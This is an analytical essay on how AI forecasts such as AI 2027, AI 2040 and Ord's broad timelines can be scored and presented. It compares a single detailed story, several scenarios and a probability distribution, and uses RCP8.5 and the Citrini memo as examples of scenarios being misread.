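Research speed matters most for the plot, because the intelligence explosion depends on it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's outside assessment of Anthropic. AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz concludes that this is several months ahead of AI 2027, whose authors put research speed five months ahead in their November update.

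METR's figure and the scenario's 1.9 measure slightly different things. The 1.9 is how much faster software research goes with AI than without it. METR compared one period with an earlier one, so its figure includes other causes of faster progress. If AI supplied 60% of the extra speed, its help alone would make progress 1.6 times as fast. But METR's figure could also understate AI's effect on software research, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period and because capabilities, unlike software research alone, also depend on computing power.

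METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is also very wide for this purpose. It covers both the scenario's early 2026, when research goes 1.5 times as fast, and its January 2027, when research goes 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't narrow the range much because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

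A five-month lead on research speed after about 19 months is a pace of about 1.25, so these three measures give paces from about 0.6 to more than 1.2. Their average would be close to 1, which is above the team's August range, but it wouldn't describe any of them. The differences matter because in the scenario, AI that can work alone for weeks is what speeds up research and brings in revenue. In reality, the revenue and probably the faster research came before AI could do such long tasks, at least according to METR's tests. That could mean the later events need less capable AI than the team thought, or that revenue is a poor guide to how close those events are.

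### The record of the 2021 story

People also trust AI 2027 because of Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, introduced it on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote there that a reader who missed the earlier story's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), whose author took 35 predictions from the years 2022 to 2024.

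| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

That is impressive for a story from before ChatGPT, particularly since the author rated all seven of the wrong predictions as harder than expert consensus. The best predictions included the size of the largest training run of 2024. But the share that was completely right fell from 78% to 44% in two years, as you would expect when each year builds on guesses about the last one. The grader also spent only about an hour on the scores, went mostly by intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027.

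The author gave each prediction 0, 1 or 2 points and reported an average of 1.43 (the counts in the table give 1.34). Another group had scored the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions at 0.82 on the same scale. The author calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story with Collier in 2026. He said his forecast about AI propaganda was basically wrong, since he had expected it to grow enormously and help split the internet into separate political camps. He also thought he had been lucky to get so many exact years right. Nardo thinks the technical forecasts in both stories mostly held up, while the political ones mostly didn't. If that is right, the record supports the first half of AI 2027 more than the second, where governments and committees make many of the important decisions.

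People may also have forgotten similar stories that proved less accurate. Suppose 20 people each write a dated story about AI, and each story has a 5% chance of looking remarkably accurate a few years later through luck alone. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and people will still be reading that one. Kokotajlo told Sun that his first attempts date from a 2019 workshop at AI Impacts, a small forecasting organisation, where people wrote scenarios of the future. Nobody seems to be publishing scorecards for those scenarios.

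Scorecards tend to cover forecasts that are already famous, and a fair estimate of how well forecasts with dates do would need to include obscure ones too. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has had several scorecards. One of them, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

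Luck doesn't fully explain the 2021 story's success, since the story got a whole sequence of developments roughly right, from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves to agents. AI 2027 is a cleaner test of Kokotajlo's forecasting ability, because a large audience was following it before anybody knew how it would turn out. When Collier asked how much the earlier success should count, Kokotajlo said "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," and pointed out that AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological change.

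### Why one path is hard to score

Forecasters who give probabilities can grade them with a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a score closer to zero is better.

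Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI takeoff begins by the end of 2027, another gives 5%, and a third person has written a story in which it happens but has given no probability.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Log, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 5% | 0.90 | −3.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| The story, read as a certainty | 0 | 0 | 1 | Minus infinity |

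If the takeoff begins in January 2028, the story gets the worst possible score, the same as if it had been wrong by fifty years. That is absurd, and it treats the story as a certain prediction, which the AI 2027 team never claimed it was. You could instead score the probability the team gave the story, but then the plot would make no difference to the score.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about who was right. If 2027 ends without a takeoff, the forecaster who gave a takeoff a 5% chance will have assigned that outcome only 1.2 times the probability that the 20% forecaster did. If a takeoff happens, the 20% forecaster will have assigned it four times the probability that the 5% forecaster did. You need dozens of events to check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events she rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. AI 2027 contains dozens of predictions, but it gives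 most of them as single values, and many would fail together if AI progress stalled.

The pace multiplier avoids this problem by giving credit for predictions that came close, but it assumes that the scenario's path is right and only its speed is in doubt. One sceptical reader, commenting on the October 2025 check, said his own expectations only start to differ significantly from the story at the beginning of 2027. That is roughly when Agent-2 becomes able to do AI research with little human help, which he mostly doesn't expect. A pace of 75% through 2026 is therefore compatible with both the story and his own view. The multiplier can be used to estimate when Agent-2 would arrive if the story were right, but not to test whether the story is right.

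A survey supports his point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers to analyse 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the actual score was 81%, so the respondents overestimated progress much as AI 2027 did. They were almost exactly right about a very hard mathematics test. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

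The survey also asked when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who expected this by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the next year's benchmark scores about equally well, so those scores can't do much to settle who is right about 2030. The survey results also show that forecasters can be about as accurate as AI 2027 on benchmarks without writing a scenario, although AI 2027 did better on revenue.

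The team seems to agree that the check is weak evidence so far. In February, it wrote that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be very confident about whether the takeoff will begin in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier to account for the scenario's pace.

### "Vaguer forecasts can't be checked at all"

The person who runs the tracker has a good reply to these complaints. Before AI 2027, they write, most AI forecasting was "vague enough to claim victory regardless of outcome". Someone who predicts only that AI will transform society can't be shown to be four months late or wrong about a merger. AI 2027 put Chinese centralisation in the middle of 2026, so people know that it missed. It also contains numbers, so they can argue about whether events are moving at 65% or 90% of its pace. Disputes over test versions and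 averaging come with making forecasts specific enough to measure.

That is a strong argument against vagueness, but a list like Lunt's avoids vagueness too, and a list with probabilities is easier to score than a story. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave ten predictions for the year with a probability for each, and its author was already reviewing them by August. One prediction gave an 80% chance that general-purpose AI wouldn't play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, a model finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, and nobody has to judge how fast events are moving compared with a story's timeline. The AI 2027 team could have put a range beside each of its 15 figures for 2025 without changing the story.

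## One story, several stories or a probability distribution

Ranges would have made AI 2027 easier to grade, but readers would still have come away with one story and one year. Some people think forecasters should publish the whole probability distribution instead, and others want several conflicting stories.

### Publishing the whole curve

The philosopher Toby Ord argued for distributions in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. He says well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that everyone should hold broad timelines, as many experts already do, rather than short or long ones.

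One of his main examples is Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines. Kokotajlo's probability curve for AGI peaked in 2028, but he gave AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

A single number doesn't convey how uncertain a forecast is. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within about a year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years away. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo had said "four years", almost everybody would have heard "three to five years". Academics who name a year may hope that people will take it as a median, but Ord thinks most people take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

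To show what the curve means for planning, he divides it into American presidential terms. The last column follows by subtraction.

| Term | Chance of arrival during it | Chance that it still hasn't arrived at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Current (to January 2029) | 28% | 72% |
| Next (to January 2033) | 35% | 37% |
| The one after (to January 2037) | 13% | 24% |
| Later | 24% | |

The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that one would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord's own curve is broader still. It forecasts when AI will arrive that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He uses the curve to make decisions, such as whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees about a one in five chance that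 such AI arrives first, so he no longer thinks it is too late to start one.

The curve leaves out how AI arrives, so Ord describes that in words. He suggests that by 2035 a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading companies, and American export controls may have led China to build a strong chip industry. But if transformative AI arrived within two years, he would bet on something like the story in AI 2027. He uses the scenario to describe the early end of the curve, which seems better than using it as a forecast of the whole curve.

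People can misread a distribution too. Ord imagines a policymaker who looks at Kokotajlo's curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a better summary than "four years", though he admits that it conveys less than the curve does. It could also do harm, because a 28% chance before January 2029 is a good reason for a government to act now. For people who aren't used to probability curves, Ord has suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

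Distributions also go out of date. Kokotajlo's March curve put the probability of arrival before 2028 below 27%. By November, he and his colleagues put it at 35–65%. Somebody who remembered only that the uncertainty was broad would have missed the change.

### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments shouldn't rely at all on estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

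Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but forecasters have no record of similar extinctions and no comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%.

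A good track record wouldn't settle who is right, because scoring rules barely detect people who exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that a perfect forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the log score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

Much of this doesn't apply to Ord's curves, which concern when AI arrives, not whether it kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones and build a record of doing it well, but they complain that forecasts of AGI dates use poor definitions. They agreed with forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. But the question defined intelligence by performance in exams, so they thought policymakers could learn very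 little from the answer. Kokotajlo's milestone is much more demanding, but that makes it harder to say when AI has passed it. Ord concedes the vagueness and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered it, but they were still right to plan for poor visibility.

The best-known reply to the essay's main argument is *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* by Hickman (2024), a Metaculus employee. Hickman points out that everybody makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible". Probabilities make such claims clear enough to compare. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened.

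Those figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the total risk the person started with. The mistake gives some support to both sides. Nobody could have found it if Hickman had written "very unlikely", but it also suggests that people who write down one in a million may have no particular number in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor would skip the calculation and choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) lists many that can be chosen without probabilities, such as protecting whistleblowers and funding research on risks. But it also describes policies that would help if AI is an ordinary technology and would make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release powerful models openly. Narayanan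 and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously for now.

That advice seems to depend on a probability. Suppose open release brings a benefit of 1 if AI stays ordinary and a loss of 9 if a superintelligence is coming. Open release is then worth doing on average only if the chance of superintelligence is below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody knows the size of the benefit or the loss either, and that a government needs a better justification for restricting people's freedom than for leaving them alone. This is a serious argument about the burden of proof, but choosing freedom as the default still involves a judgment about how likely superintelligence is.

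Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to write dated scenarios. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they say the AI 2027 team often asks what they expect 2027 to look like, and they answer that it will be much like 2025. When the team then asks about 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that scenario forecasting makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence, because the effects of technology depend on choices people haven't made yet. "Much like 2025" is still a forecast, though, and some details would make it easier to check.

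### Ten endings and no odds

Forecasters can also publish several stories. One of the best documented sets is *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It contains five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate with capable agents. The other three are "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Takeoff".

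The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. One was whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, and another was whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict it. The team treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible futures.

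It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race in a world where AI can't automate research, which removes 128 of the 512. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with help from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The work took from August 2024 to April 2025. (The British government's science office used a similar method for GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining six uncertainties into five stories.)

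A set like this is good for testing a plan. A ministry can test its policy on open models against "A bright winter", where open models make AI cheap and widely available. It can then test the same policy against "Decentralised mayhem", where a research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model and hackers use the uncensored versions for mass attacks. Both endings follow from the same opening, but a single story would include only one of them.

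The set doesn't show how likely each future is. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility, not about which was more probable. The set also isn't a representative sample of possible futures. The team left out worlds in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, explaining that it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That is a sensible way to choose exercises, but a reader who doesn't know about it may conclude that open models usually lead to disaster.

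Readers who want probabilities will make up their own when a report gives none. Two of the ten endings are plateaus, so a reader might put the chance of a plateau at about 20%. *Preparing for the age of AI*, a German set of three projections for the next 36 months from the appliedAI Institute, gave its own plateau a 5% chance in August 2026. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two institutes define a plateau differently and wrote more than a year apart. But because the 5% is stated, readers can dispute it and the institute can revise it.

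Leaving out probabilities causes the most trouble when events begin to favour one story. In "Plateau", progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but METR's November figures showed that the length of tasks AI can do was still doubling every few months. This is strong evidence against "Plateau", but the story was never given a probability that could be lowered, so it still appears unchanged beside the other four.

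A minister who would rather not deal with AI can therefore choose "Plateau" and truthfully say that experts consider it plausible. Ord has the same worry about distributions. He compares such a minister to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, since the experts find that credible too. An unweighted set of scenarios makes this easier, because it gives the minister no probability to ignore.

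### What happened to RCP8.5

Climate researchers have used sets of scenarios for decades, and the Centre for Future Generations names one of these sets among its models. The researchers have also argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider warned that users would guess how likely each emissions scenario was if the scientists who wrote the scenarios didn't tell them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that the kind of probabilities natural scientists use don't suit questions about what societies will choose to do.

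The next generation of scenarios gave Schneider's warning some support. Researchers chose four pathways for greenhouse gases so that climate models could explore a wide range of warming. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it produces by 2100. It assumed a large population, slow improvement in technology, heavy coal use and no policies to limit climate change. It was near the top of the range even among scenarios without climate policy.

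Many people nevertheless called it "business as usual". The phrase can mean that governments adopt no new climate policies, which was true of RCP8.5. It can also mean what will probably happen if the world carries on as it is, which is a much stronger claim. The researchers who set out the pathway in 2011 had also used the phrase. Scientists had a good technical reason to run their models on RCP8.5, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. As a result, many studies of climate damage described an extreme future, and journalists reported it as the expected one.

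In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case climate scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. They wrote that it required a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies would lead to about 3°C.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that the pathway matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%, and was still the best match up to 2050 under the policies of the time. Hausfather and Peters answered that much of this agreement came from land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. Schwalm and his colleagues did not accept this. The two groups disagreed partly about which period mattered, since a pathway can be useful for 2040 and very unlikely for 2100. In 2021 the UN's climate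 panel judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low, but kept a scenario of this kind in its assessment.

RCP8.5 was published alongside three other scenarios and was still misread. Publishing several stories therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will hear about several. The most dramatic one can become the default, particularly if it has a convenient name and nobody has given it a probability. The comparison with AI 2027 is limited, because the climate researchers never offered RCP8.5 as their best guess.

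### "A scenario, not a prediction"

The AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to hold it back until 2040. Despite its title, then, the scenario is not a second forecast with a later date for superintelligence. The team says it may write another big scenario but hasn't promised one.

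*AI 2040* also presents a small set of scenarios. According to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, it sketches four alternatives to the deal: sabotaging China's programme, spending some of America's lead on safety, racing at full speed and halting indefinitely. In a discussion on AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author said these were less detailed and had deliberately vague endings. Unlike the Centre for Future Generations, the team attached odds. TIMEWELL gives 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for the full-speed race, while the summary of a July interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, which may explain the difference.

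The label seems to have worked. Axios' *First look* described the scenario as a prescription, and reported Kokotajlo's view that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander called it a wish list. The authors give the plan at most a one in five chance, so readers who know this can't accuse them of predicting it.

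But only part of the scenario fits that label. The deal is a recommendation, while the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 without a deal is a forecast. Much of what follows the deal is also a forecast, including an economy that roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still working by 2036–37. If the predicted consequences of the deal are badly wrong, the plan may be a bad one, so readers should check them as carefully as any other prediction.

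Five months earlier, a similar label had much less effect. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, with "thought exercise" in the subtitle and the sentence "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. The rest is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, in which AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2% and American shares have fallen 38% from their peak. The memo includes invented headlines, attributed to real news organisations, about real companies such as Mastercard and Zendesk. At the end it returns to February 2026 and reminds readers that none of this has happened.

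Share prices fell the next trading day. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, blames the memo for an 821-point drop in the Dow Jones index and for falls of 6.6% at the delivery company DoorDash and nearly 13% at IBM. The evidence doesn't support blaming the memo for all of this, because other news also moves markets and the memo never mentions IBM. The link to DoorDash is more convincing, since the memo calls it "the poster child" for companies that AI will ruin. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days.

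The economist Paul Krugman thought the reaction resembled an older one. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, recalls the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners although the announcer occasionally told them it was a drama. (Historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic.)

Investors may have understood the label. If DoorDash shares would lose two-thirds of their value in Citrini's world, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability investors gave that world would explain a 6.6% fall. That is a large shift for one essay to cause, but it isn't the same mistake as believing the memo came from 2028. Others may have sold only because they expected everybody else to.

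Calling a scenario "not a prediction" shows what its writers are prepared to defend, but readers must still judge how likely the events are, after several thousand words written to make the events feel real. AI 2040's label had several advantages over Citrini's. AI 2040 has "Plan A" in its title, a plan has an obvious purpose other than prediction, and the team gave odds. Citrini's title refers to a crisis in 2028, and its disclaimer gives no odds. The audiences also differed, since Citrini's readers might have investments to sell in response, while readers of a scenario about a treaty would not.

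### One forecast written three ways

Suppose a government is deciding in early 2026 whether to pay for devices that would let the United States and China check each other's use of AI chips. Its forecaster accepts the probabilities in Ord's table and could present them in any of the three formats.

**As a distribution.** "There is a 28% chance that AI of this kind arrives before January 2029, 35% that it arrives in the following four years, and 37% that it comes later or never." The government can use this to judge whether it has time. Devices ready by January 2029 have a 72% chance of being in time, and devices ready by January 2033 have a 37% chance, so the four-year delay lowers that chance by 35 percentage points.

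**As three short stories with odds.**

- *Early, 28%.* One American company automates its own research in 2028. The president and the main chip makers are the same as in 2026.
- *Middle, 35%.* AI agents spread through ordinary businesses first, and a new president takes office after an election fought partly over jobs.
- *Late, 37%.* Several of today's leading AI companies go bankrupt. By the mid-2030s China makes its own advanced chips.

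The early and late stories help the government decide what to build. A device that works only on American chips might be enough in the early story and useless in the late one. Even a carefully drawn probability distribution couldn't have shown this difference.

A forecast written as one detailed story might read: "In March 2028 an AI takes over the company's coding. In May the two governments agree in principle to inspections. Engineers need 14 months to install the inspection devices, but by September the AI is doing most of the research." In this story the devices are ready, but they aren't installed in time. Someone who was only estimating dates might never have asked how long installation takes.

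She would note above the detailed story that it describes one way the early case could go, that the early case has a 28% chance, and that this exact version is much less likely.

| Format | Question it answers best | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Will we be ready in time? | "Nobody knows, so we can wait" |
| Several stories | Will the plan work in different conditions? | "They are all equally likely", or "I'll take the one I like" |
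| One detailed story | What has to happen before what? | "They think this is what will happen, on these dates" |

Writing all three stories at full length would take years, since AI 2027 and AI 2040 each took about a year or more. But most of them need only a paragraph. AI 2040 already comes close to this, with one long story, several short ones and a probability for each plan.
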